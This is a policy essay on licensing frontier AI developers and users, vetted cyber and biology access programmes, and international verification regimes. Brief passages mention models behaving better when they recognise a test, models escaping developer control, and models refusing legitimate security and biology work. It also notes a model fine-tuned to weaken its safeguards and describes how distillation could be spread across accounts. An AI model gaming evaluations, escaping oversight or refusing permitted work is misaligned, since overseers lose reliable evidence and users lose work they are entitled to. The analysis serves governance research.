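The calculation also assumes that real attackers behave like the testers and that the model behaves the same way in testing and in real use. Attackers may be more inventive, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. More testing reduces the error due to chance but does little about either of these problems.

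Legislators therefore have to decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Belfield would allow a training run only if the regulator was satisfied that the risk was low, so doubt would count against the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to justify an order at the hearing, so doubt would usually favour the developer. This is the most important difference between a licence and an emergency power. The stricter rule seems right, at least for publishing the weights of a frontier model.

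### Fines, suspension and withdrawal

The proposed fines look small compared with Anthropic's revenue, which Tech Times UK puts at an annual rate of $65 billion, or about $178 million a day.

| Violation | Maximum fine | Share of $178 million |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to register under the FRONTIER Act | $10,000 a day | 0.006 per cent |
| Breaking the FRONTIER Act's reporting or audit rules | $1 million a day for each violation | 0.6 per cent |
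| Breaking the Kill Switch Act's ordinary rules | $2 million a day | 1.1 per cent |
| Disobeying a FRONTIER Act emergency order | $10 million a day for each violation | 5.6 per cent |
| Disobeying a Kill Switch Act order | $20 million a day | 11 per cent |

At that rate, Anthropic would take about five seconds to earn enough to pay a day's fine for failing to register. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with revenue of $65 billion, the maximum would be almost $2 billion. A percentage works better than a fixed sum because the fine grows with the company. But a young company with a dangerous model may have hardly any revenue, and the EU's €15 million alternative helps in that case.

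Suspension is often a stronger threat, since the developer loses income and its rivals gain customers. The regulator should start with the smallest measure that deals with the danger. The Kill Switch Act lists some useful measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability, or moving users to an earlier version. The last is particularly important for hospitals and other essential services. As a condition of the licence, a regulator could require developers to keep an approved older version ready.

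If the regulator withdraws the licence altogether, the developer still has the weights. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would have officials supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system. The Kill Switch Act would instead require a company to preserve the weights after an order so that investigators could study them. Keeping one copy under heavy guard until the investigation ends seems better than destroying the evidence immediately, unless the guards can't reliably prevent theft or escape.

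The regulator also has to stop the company from training a replacement. Under Belfield's proposal, only developers that accept oversight could accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. If the company rents its chips, the regulator could tell compute providers to refuse its new training orders. If it has its own data centres, the regulator would need to inspect them or order the company to disconnect some of the machines.

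The FRONTIER Act would also allow up to 10 years in prison for people who wilfully break an emergency order. Sanders and Casar's bill would allow up to 20 years, and in their summary they promise a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. The bill's criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, according to Reason. This could discourage developers from testing their models, because a test that finds a banned ability also produces evidence of a possible crime. A licensing law could protect developers that promptly report such a discovery and stop using the model, and reserve prison for people who hide it.

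## Licensing users of AI models

A developer's licence doesn't settle who may use the finished model. A pupil doing homework and a security firm testing a client's network by trying to break into it may both use the same model, and a rule that suits one would be unreasonable for the other.

| Group | Example | What they control | Sensible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who chat with a model | A pupil asking about the French Revolution | Their own questions | None |
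| Businesses that build on a model | An insurer with a claims assistant | Instructions, data and tools | A short declaration |
| People who modify a model | A firm that trains it further on its own data | Its abilities and safeguards | A licence if the change makes it more dangerous |
| Vetted specialists | Penetration testers, who attack a client's systems with permission | Work that the model normally refuses to do | Individual approval |

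### Why almost nobody would license ordinary users

Only two of the eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, those by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, include licences for developers or users. *The AI Driver's Licence*, posted on an internet forum, is unusual in proposing a licence for users, aimed mainly at malicious use and accidents within organisations.

An examiner of AI users would mostly be looking for bad intentions, which are easier to hide from an examiner than bad driving. Suppose a country has 50 million users and one in 100,000 of them would attempt a serious attack. The regulator would have to license 50 million people to stop 500, most of whom could show a valid passport and pass a test. It is much cheaper for the developer to block dangerous requests, whoever makes them.

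Ball and Ramakrishnan would also focus less on rules about particular uses and more on the large developers. But blocking requests works badly when attackers and defenders can make the same request, and it may stop working once somebody modifies the model.

### The application licence

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and colleagues, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Besides licences for computing power and training, it proposes an application licence for companies that build on a licensed model.

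In the American version, ControlAI would require these companies to declare how they will use the model and in which sectors. This should stop a company from getting a dangerous general-purpose model approved for one harmless use and then selling it for others. Approval would be automatic if the application closely resembled one that already had a licence and involved no significant increase in capability. A medical product would still need the usual medical approval.

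Every business would fill in a form, but only those that made the model significantly more capable would have to wait for a decision. If 100,000 businesses applied in a year and 1 per cent needed a review, the regulator would have 1,000 cases to review, compared with perhaps 24 releases from the frontier developers. The workload depends heavily on what counts as a significant increase in capability, which ControlAI doesn't define.

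#### Does this company need a licence?

A company might use a licensed model to answer questions about its clients' computer networks. It might first let the model read network diagrams and error logs, then let it run commands on clients' servers so that it can repair faults itself, and finally train it further on reports of past break-ins, including working attack code.

The amount of computing power is little help in deciding. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each weight and each token (a word or part of a word). If the model has 200 billion weights and the reports contain a billion tokens, the total is:

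6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10⁹ = 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is about one 8,000th of ControlAI's threshold for a training licence. It would take about 840 H100-hours with the chips running at 40 per cent of full speed, and would cost about $1,700 at $2 an hour.

The regulator therefore needs test results. Suppose it gives each version the same 200 hacking tasks on simulated networks:

| Version | Tasks completed | Decision |
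|---|---|---|
| Original licensed model | 24 (12 per cent) | Already licensed |
| Reads diagrams and logs | 26 (13 per cent) | Automatic approval |
| Also runs commands | 30 (15 per cent) | Short review of its permissions |
| Also has further training | 70 (35 per cent) | Full review before use |

With 200 tasks, a difference of up to about seven percentage points could easily be chance, so only the further training clearly made the model better at hacking. The ability to run commands is still worth reviewing, because a model with access to real servers can do damage without being more capable. ControlAI would let the regulator forbid access to outside systems if the access is unsafe by design, even when the owner has agreed to it. A reasonable condition here would require an employee to approve any command that deletes data or changes passwords.

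A trigger based only on ability would miss some dangerous modifications. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber from its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly to make it refuse less. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the new model completed 95.0 per cent of a set of advanced hacking requests, against 1.5 per cent for the original. Yet OpenAI put both models in the same risk category, and the original did better on one standard test of writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). The modification reduced the model's refusals far more than it changed its abilities. An application licence should therefore also cover changes that weaken a model's safeguards.

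### Vetted access in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic already run something close to a licensing system for specialists, except that the companies themselves grant permission. One reason is that frontier models were refusing requests from many people who defend computer networks, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI responded in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

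| Programme and level | Who can apply | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on a company's systems, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
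| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Much the same as Defense Access |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests and research on flaws |

OpenAI also uses the higher levels to limit who can use its newest models with fewer refusals. Daybreak Blue users get GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard safeguards, and even organisations with Daybreak Red need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

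#### Who qualifies

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the evidence a penetration-testing firm needs to qualify for Red Team Access. A firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a security flaw. A smaller firm without either must have existed for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, publish information about its services and show evidence of recent work. All applicants at this level must confirm that they run background checks on staff and use company-controlled devices.

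Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions. It limits Red Team Access to 75 people per organisation and Specialized Access to 25, and reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government.

An organisation with a good record may still be refused access. In October, Anthropic listed among its grounds for refusal the risk that someone could divert a capability or that a government could compel an organisation to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

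#### Identity, records and withdrawal

Anthropic asks individual applicants for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may require a live selfie. It also asks businesses for their legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic promises in *Identity verification on Claude* not to train models on this data, but it can look at the records when necessary, such as during an appeal.

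OpenAI also checks individuals' government identity documents, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. It then requires them to sign in with a physical security key, so a thief who has only the password can't get in. The key holds a secret that nobody can copy to another device, and it sends OpenAI a signed statement identifying the key's model.

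Anthropic requires participants in the programme to let it keep data from their use of the models so that it can look for misuse. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and people can review the flags by default. Some organisations are exempt from the data retention requirement. The exemption protects their clients' secrets but leaves investigators less to examine after an attack. A licensing law could let these organisations keep the records themselves, provided they store them in a form they cannot alter and hand them over under a court order.

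Access can end suddenly. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and using that access to serve customers without approval is grounds for removal. If an organisation exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

OpenAI withdraws an individual's approval if they turn off the required account security, and turning it back on doesn't automatically restore access. OpenAI also removed some people from Daybreak Blue because of a technical error in its verification process, and asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff can't overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

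#### Access for biologists

The rules for biology rely more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to have a research purpose that fits its mission, and allows only the uses in its approved application, such as vaccine development. The terms also cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls against disloyal employees and a named person who oversees access. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. OpenAI can end access without a refund.

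Through its separate *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI gives select institutions a less restricted service after considering their biosafety and security controls. In describing the program, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can hinder useful research.

Anthropic has moved more slowly. Its *Expanding support for scientists* explains that the company's Fable models would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development, so researchers in these fields would have to use its less capable Opus models. The company was working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models and had enrolled its first participants. Users approved for cybersecurity work are still subject to the same biological safeguards.

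### Lessons from explosives, drugs and pathogens

Governments have long licensed people who need dangerous materials for legitimate work. American licensing systems resemble vetted access in some ways, but officials make the decisions.

| Subject | Who approves access | Check on people | What an inspector can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives | Background checks on managers and on staff who handle explosives | Stock and sales records |
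| Controlled drugs | Drug Enforcement Administration | Professional licence and past offences | Stock, orders and prescriptions |
| The most dangerous pathogens | Health or agriculture officials | FBI security assessment | Samples, laboratory and access records |
| Restricted AI abilities | The developer | Identity documents, plus evidence of expertise at higher levels | Requests and answers, if someone has kept them |

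A quarry can detect missing dynamite by checking its stock against its records, but a similar check can't detect a user copying a model's answer, because copying removes nothing. Pathogens are the closest comparison, because someone can grow a large supply from a tiny sample. Counting them is therefore less useful, so the government pays more attention to who enters the laboratory.

The police also have information that an AI company lacks. A passport check can confirm an applicant's identity, but it won't reveal that he is under investigation for extortion. A government could run the background check and send the developer only a yes or no. People who are refused an explosives licence can ask for a hearing and then go to court. AI specialists who are refused a licence should have a similar right, particularly if they need the model to earn a living.

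Explosives law also suggests a way to keep the number of licences small. A landowner who hires a blasting contractor doesn't need an explosives licence. Similarly, under Anthropic's rules for managed services, an approved security firm can use the model on a customer's behalf, but the customer receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

### Ways round a user licence

#### Stolen and resold accounts

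Physical keys are a good defence against theft but not against a customer who sells access. The seller can pass a buyer's questions to the model and send back the answers while keeping the key. OpenAI forbids this kind of sharing, resale and relaying. It can look for signs such as one account working on many unrelated networks at all hours, though a busy security firm's account may show a similar pattern.

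An AI company punishes users mainly by closing their accounts. A statutory licence could add fines or prison for users who sell their access, and investigators could pose as buyers to catch them. These powers seem to me a better reason for government involvement than any weakness in the companies' identity checks.

#### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation requires many answers from a model, but they can all be answers the model is allowed to give. Suppose a rival wants a million answers of 1,000 tokens each. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, they would cost $25,000. If the rival spread the requests over 1,000 accounts for a month, each account would receive about 33 answers a day, which looks like ordinary use.

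Checking every user's identity would make it more expensive for a rival to copy a model from its answers. But if the rival paid 1,000 people $50 each to verify an account, its bill would rise to only $75,000, which is trivial for an AI company. Developers would probably do better to look for accounts with related payments or similar questions. Limits on vetted users help more, because they make it harder to collect the answers that ordinary customers can't get. However, a rival could still copy a model's general reasoning from harmless answers and add dangerous knowledge later.

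#### Open-weight models

A user licence can't cover people who run an open-weight model themselves, so it works only while the restricted models are clearly better than the open ones. The blog of the software company MindStudio reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, expected the leading Chinese models to catch up with Mythos within six months. It also reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball expected Mythos's abilities to spread in 6 to 18 months, partly through open models.

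Even a short lead over attackers helps if defenders use it to fix flaws. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws that could give an attacker greater control of a machine, all in the core of one popular operating system. If attackers will have a comparable model within a year, the system's owners have until then to fix the flaws and get users to install the updates.

### Privacy and unequal access

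Identity checks create a risk even for people who have done nothing wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* explains that the system turns a selfie into a template of the person's face. If that template is stolen, the person can't change their face as they would a password. Investors in the identity-check company Persona include Peter Thiel's venture firm, which has also invested in Anthropic. The chat service Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 but dropped it after users objected.

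For ordinary users, the harms of licensing seem far greater than the gain in safety. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and violent partners, and some would stop if they had to show a passport first. A dissident might have good reason to fear that the government could obtain the records. Penetration testers give up much less, because their clients already expect to know who they are.

Vetted access also favours large, established organisations. An independent researcher can't apply for the higher levels at either company, and a new security firm may have to wait a year unless it has an accreditation or a published discovery. Daybreak isn't available in every region, so a hospital in an excluded country may have to defend itself with weaker tools while its attackers use a resold account or an open model. *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* (Giftson T, 2025) also found the licensing framework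 in that plan inequitable.

Having officials choose the users wouldn't necessarily be fairer. A commenter on *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access* pointed out that corrupt officials could demand bribes for a place on an approved list. To widen access, a government could instead pay universities or national cybersecurity centres to let independent researchers use restricted models under supervision. It could also pay them to do security work for hospitals and small firms that would never qualify for access themselves.

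## Agreeing common standards between countries and responding to breaches

A developer that cannot get a training licence in one country may try another. One lax government can weaken other countries' rules, because customers anywhere can use a model over the internet and thieves can copy its weights. Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls such a country a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. A strict country also gains little time by acting alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

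### Four designs for common rules

Under mutual recognition, each government accepts the others' licences as equal to its own. Chinese law accepts foreign aircrew's licences if their home country's requirements meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency (Trager, Harack and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, 2023).

Trager and colleagues propose a stronger system, in which an International AI Organization would certify whole countries and its members would restrict trade with any country that lacked a certificate. Belfield proposes an international agency to set standards and check compliance, backed by an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that comply. Scher and colleagues go furthest, proposing a treaty that would cap training worldwide and gather nearly all AI chips into monitored sites.

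| Design | Who issues licences | Who inspects | Why a country would join | What a non-member loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | National regulators | Each regulator inspects its own companies | Its developers need only one licence | Its developers must apply again in each market |
| Certification of countries | National regulators | National regulators, whom the international body audits | Access to members' markets and chips | AI sales to members, and chips from them |
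| Agency with a chip agreement | National regulators | National regulators at first, and later the agency too | The newest chips, and help with using AI | The newest chips |
| Treaty with caps and monitored sites | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve each larger run | US and Chinese teams, and the treaty's technical body | Protection from other countries' dangerous AI | Its chip supply, and possibly its data centres |

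Mutual recognition costs little and saves developers from repeating the same tests in a dozen countries, but it also encourages them to apply wherever the regulator is most lenient. A minimum standard and peer review would help. Testing bodies in the International Electrotechnical Commission already review one another, and its rules forbid countries from duplicating tests. For AI, governments could start by recognising one another's test results, while each still decides for itself whether to allow a release.

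#### Certification and trade bans

To be certified under Trager and colleagues' plan, a country might have to license large models, their developers and large data centres, and show that it could enforce the licences. It would also have to ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. In the stronger version, members would also have to ban exports of chips and other inputs to those countries. Small countries without specialist inspectors could ask the international body to monitor their companies for them.

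International agreements often fail because each government would rather leave the cost of punishing an offender to the others. Under this arrangement, every member's law already requires the punishment, so a government that wanted to keep trading with the offender would have to change its law and risk its own certificate. Trager and colleagues accept that the arrangement could break down if a few large markets left.

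The import ban would be hard to enforce. Customs officers can test a toy for lead paint, but they can't tell by inspecting it which AI model its designers used. The chip ban is more practical. The plan also leaves out AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could avoid the rules by moving a forbidden training run to its defence ministry.

#### An agency and a chip agreement

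Belfield models the agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the proposed Secure Chips Agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT bars its members from exporting nuclear material to countries that do not accept the IAEA's safeguards, and the chip agreement would work the same way. Only a few countries would need to join at first, because the most important companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A buyer could not evade the agreement for long by stockpiling chips, since they go out of date within a few years.

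The agency would also help members use AI, for example by providing training and computing power. Without this help, countries that have no frontier developers would accept inspections but gain little from joining.

Belfield expects China to stay out at first, because of its objections to US chip controls, Western fears of espionage and general hostility. That would be a serious gap, because the agreement would not bind the main rival of the United States, which also makes some of its own AI chips. Large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might also resent having to qualify. But an excluded country would at least know what it must do to get chips, which it would not under a simple export ban.

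#### A treaty led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared sites. Each country would then update its register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the treaty, and either country could veto any decision. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without being a member, as it already does for its nuclear plants through an arrangement with the IAEA and the United States.

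Countries would join mainly because they feared that someone would build an AI able to destroy humanity. Members would also get access to computing power for permitted uses, and they could impose economic sanctions on countries that refused to join. A government that doesn't share the fear would see the treaty as freezing its AI industry and giving two rivals a veto over its future.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also want to be able to halt large training runs, but they rely more on the chips themselves. A chip might stop working after a fixed amount of computation or when its licence expires. They compare this to payroll tax, which an employer withholds before the worker is paid, with audits afterwards to catch evasion. A cheat would have to defeat the hardware before starting, and governments would have less to argue about later. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that many of these mechanisms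 are not ready, and the millions of chips already in use would lack them.

Governments can start with one design and change it later. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major countries could start a regime and use trade to draw in others. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged approach that begins with transparency. Allies could probably agree on shared tests and chip sales within a few years, but worldwide caps on training need China's consent.

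### Lessons from nuclear power, aviation and banking

#### Nuclear safeguards

The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Its inspectors check whether the uranium and plutonium on site match the operator's records, and they check more often when a country could turn the material into a bomb more quickly. The agency has traditionally aimed to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

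An AI inspectorate could likewise schedule visits according to how long a site would need to complete a forbidden training run. A site with 100 H100s would need nearly eight years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so annual visits would be more than enough. A site with 3,250 could finish in 90 days, so an annual visit would probably come too late.

Inspectors detected a problem with North Korea's plutonium declaration 14 years before the country tested a bomb, but governments could not agree on an effective response. In 1992 the IAEA's measurements of North Korean plutonium did not match what the country had declared, and in February 1993 the agency demanded access to two undeclared sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The agency reported the country to the UN Security Council, which called for cooperation but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze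 North Korea's plutonium production from 1994, but the country left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Belfield defends the nuclear comparison against critics who say that AI is intangible. He agrees that a finished model is intangible, but says a frontier training run is not, because it needs expensive machines and a lot of electricity. A bigger difference is that plutonium is suspicious wherever it is found, while the same chips can serve customers one week and train a forbidden model the next. Inspectors therefore have to check how the chips are being used as well as count them. The nuclear powers also share an interest in keeping the bomb from other countries. Trager and colleagues point out that the leading AI powers have less in common, and that some might use inspections to learn about their rivals' best companies.

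#### Aviation audits

ICAO audits governments rather than airlines. Its auditors look at a country's aviation laws, how it licenses airlines and crews, and whether it deals with safety problems. A full round of audits that began in 2005 took six years. ICAO has since moved to continuous monitoring and chooses which countries to visit partly by risk. It publishes the results but cannot ground an aircraft.

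When a country falls short of the International Civil Aviation Organization's (ICAO) safety standards, other governments impose the penalty. In 2015 ICAO reported a significant safety concern about how Thailand certified its airlines. That December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States. Thailand checked its airlines again under stricter procedures, and ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017.

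The same method would work for a country that wants to sell AI services abroad, but it would do little to restrain a government that wants a powerful model for its own use, because it doesn't need foreign customers. Aviation regulators also learn from crashes, while regulators of frontier AI may have no small accidents to learn from before a very large one.

#### Peer review of financial crime controls

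The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering, and experts from other countries assess whether each country meets them. They examine its laws and judge 11 practical outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. The last round of reviews took about a decade, and the current one is meant to take six years. For AI, assessors could check both whether the law bans undeclared training runs and how many the regulator has found.

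FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list", and banks elsewhere become more careful about dealing with them. The list works because most countries need foreign banks. FATF listed the United Arab Emirates in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after the government had increased investigations and penalties.

Six years between reviews of AI regulators is too long, since developers may release several generations of models in that time. FATF is also vulnerable to politics because it decides by consensus. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not put Russia on either of its lists that year, although Ukraine asked it to.

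### From suspicion to penalty

A common set of rules needs an agreed response to a suspected breach, so that governments don't have to invent one during a crisis. The table combines Scher and colleagues' procedures, used for the first three steps, with Belfield's chip agreement and Trager and colleagues' trade bans. Several of the protections against false alarms are additions to these proposals.

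| Step | Who decides | Timing | Protection against a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Any member | The accused country acknowledges it within 36 hours and explains within five days | The exchange stays confidential |
| Challenge inspection | The treaty's council | Inspectors get access within 24 hours | The accused country must accept the inspectors, and each country faces at most 20 inspections a year |
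| Finding | The council, with advice from its technical body | No fixed deadline | The accused country sees the evidence and can reply |
| Suspension of chip supply | The chip-exporting members | Immediately after a finding | The suspension expires unless members renew it |
| Trade measures | Each member, under laws it has already passed | If the country still refuses to comply | Members lift them when a new inspection confirms compliance |

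Many suspicions will have innocent explanations. A jump in a site's electricity use, for example, might come from a new cooling system or a popular product. A confidential query lets the accused country explain the jump without defending itself in public. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 10 days for a reply, but Scher and colleagues propose up to 5 because digital developments can spread quickly.

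If the explanation isn't convincing, a team goes to a particular site at short notice to carry out a challenge inspection. While the team waits for access, officials from another member country may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This should stop anyone from driving away with the chips, though staff could still delete files.

#### The veto problem

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China must both approve any challenge inspection or finding of a breach. Each can therefore block inspections of its own territory and findings against itself, which makes the treaty hardest to enforce against the two countries most able to break it.

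The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it within 12 hours. An AI treaty could copy this rule, so that an inspection would take place unless both the United States and China opposed it.

It is hard to agree on who should decide whether a country has breached the standards. If the accused country could not vote, its rival alone would decide, which neither would accept. One option is for technical experts from several other countries to establish the facts, such as how many chips were present and what they had been computing, while governments decide the penalty. The accused country could still reject the experts' report, but could not stop them from producing it.

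The problem is more serious because the treaty also lets any single member take "protective actions" against a country that is trying to build superintelligence. These can include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. A member needs credible evidence and must normally try measures such as sanctions first, but the council reviews the action only afterwards. On paper, then, China would need the council's approval to send inspectors to an American data centre but not to bomb it. Members promise not to retaliate against justified strikes, but a nuclear-armed country cannot be relied on to keep that promise.

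#### Inspections that find nothing

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. A government may fear that requesting one will expose its spies, provoke an inspection in return, or embarrass it if inspectors find nothing. An AI treaty should therefore include routine inspections at short notice, some at randomly chosen sites, so that a visit does not imply an accusation.

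If an accusation has become public and inspectors find nothing wrong, the council should say so publicly. It could also make a country that requests inspections recklessly pay for the disruption. If an inspection is inconclusive, perhaps because the operator has lost its records, members could ask the operator to shut down that cluster until it can account for how the cluster was used, without stopping chip sales to the whole country.

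Countries may also have reason to act before an official finding. After a Russian airliner crashed in Egypt in 2015, Britain stopped flights to and from the airport the plane had left, without waiting for ICAO. Chip exporters could similarly delay deliveries for a few weeks during an inspection. The delay would do little harm to a country that had complied, but chips would be difficult to recover once delivered.

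Suspending chip supply works slowly, because an offending country keeps the chips it already has. It would not stop a training run under way, and it would have less effect on a country with its own chip factories. Trade measures have a wider effect, and Trager and colleagues cite research that found treaties with trade or financial penalties were the most likely to achieve their aims. But these penalties also hurt the countries that impose them, particularly when the offender has a large economy.

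### When a penalty deters

A government that weighs only costs and benefits will obey a rule if the expected penalty is larger than what it would gain by cheating:

probability of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose a secret training run would bring a country $20 billion in business, and being caught would cost it $60 billion in lost chips and trade. The country could expect to profit from cheating only if the chance of detection were below one in three. At a 40 per cent chance, the expected penalty is $24 billion, which exceeds the gain, but at 25 per cent it falls to $15 billion.

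Now suppose the government believes that the model would give it a decisive military and economic advantage worth $2 trillion. Even if detection were certain, the $60 billion penalty would be only 3 per cent of the gain. At a 40 per cent chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $5 trillion to deter it. The government might also expect to avoid paying, since other countries may not dare to punish one that has become much stronger than they are.

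Detection is more useful if it comes early enough to stop the run, because the cheat then loses the gain as well as paying the penalty. But with these figures, the chance of stopping the run in time would still have to be just over 97 per cent:

$2 trillion ÷ ($2 trillion + $60 billion) = 0.971

No inspection system could guarantee compliance, so it is also important to reduce what governments expect to gain from cheating. Scher and colleagues argue that racing to superintelligence is a loss for everyone, because even the winner could not control it. A government that believed this would have no reason to cheat, but one that thought it had a 90 per cent chance of keeping control might still take the risk.

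Some governments might also cheat because they expect their rivals to do so. Inspections help even if penalties are weak, because a country that can see its rival keeping the rules has less reason to start a secret programme.

### Would rivals agree?

The United States and China probably wouldn't agree to cap AI training. A cap would take away the American lead and might leave China permanently behind, so both could see it as a defeat. Each would have to let the other's inspectors into sites that hold its most valuable commercial secrets and possibly military ones. Because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs, each would also worry that the other could cheat at a site too small to notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to stop.

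The history of biological weapons supports this pessimism. The 1972 convention banning them has no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while building a huge secret programme. When negotiators tried to add inspections in the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against them to protect its trade secrets. AI companies could make the same argument, and they would have more at stake.

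Supporters can reply that the United States and the Soviet Union made several arms agreements despite deeply distrusting each other. The Soviet Union long refused on-site inspections, so the first agreements in the 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. The START treaty of 1991 required each country to retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years.

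Countries have also accepted limits below what they already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. But the treaty later failed. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and a new naval race followed.

Arms control shows that rivals can agree when each fears an unlimited race more than it values the chance of winning, and each can check on the other. Missiles suited such agreements because governments could count silos by satellite and missiles had no commercial use. A frontier model may be worth billions of dollars a year, and satellite images don't show what a data centre is training. An agreement on large training runs is therefore possible, but it would need a stronger shared fear than either government has shown and more intrusive inspections than the early missile treaties had. An agreement to warn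 each other about accidents is much easier because neither side has to give up anything it values.

### Diplomacy up to December 2026

The United States and China have begun with an easier kind of agreement. At the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their officials had discussed AI during trade talks in September, shortly before the visit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

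The US and Chinese announcements of their talks use different terms. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House, which called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because President Trump dislikes the term AI, and gave their purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". China's State Council used almost the same words but kept the term AI. A diplomat might want the two terms distinguished more clearly, since a treaty on superintelligence would cover very different things from a treaty on all AI.

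The summit produced no major breakthroughs, as Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. They planned the next AI talks for November. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun. Neither government has announced a common licence, a limit on training or any inspections.

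American allies have done more technical work. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of government AI safety institutes. The British and American institutes had already agreed to run at least one joint test and consider exchanging staff. Belfield sees this network as the most likely beginning of an international agency, because institutes that agree on how to run a test have in effect written a standard.

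The Seoul meeting also gave governments until a summit in Paris to identify the level at which a model's risks become severe. The Paris summit ended in February 2025 without agreement on that level, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its final declaration.

The United Nations includes nearly every country but has little power over AI. Its members adopted a Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and in August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue between governments. The panel can assess evidence about risks, which might help governments agree on what to regulate, but it has no right to inspect data centres.

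The United States and China could already use their incident channel for a query, the lowest step on the ladder. For example, if American officials suspected that a Chinese model had escaped its developer's control, they could ask China about it before deciding that China had attacked them. But China would not have to reply within five days, and the officials could not request an inspection if the answer was unconvincing.

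## Verifying what declared data centres do

Koopmanschap and Barten divide checking an international AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as limits on computing power tighten, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. Keeping monitored chips within the rules is easier, since inspectors know where the chips are and can order the whole site shut down as a last resort.

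A shutdown would also stop all the lawful work at the site, and few countries would accept frequent shutdowns. Inspectors therefore need to know what the chips have been computing, preferably without seeing the developer's secrets.

### Shavit's scheme for training runs

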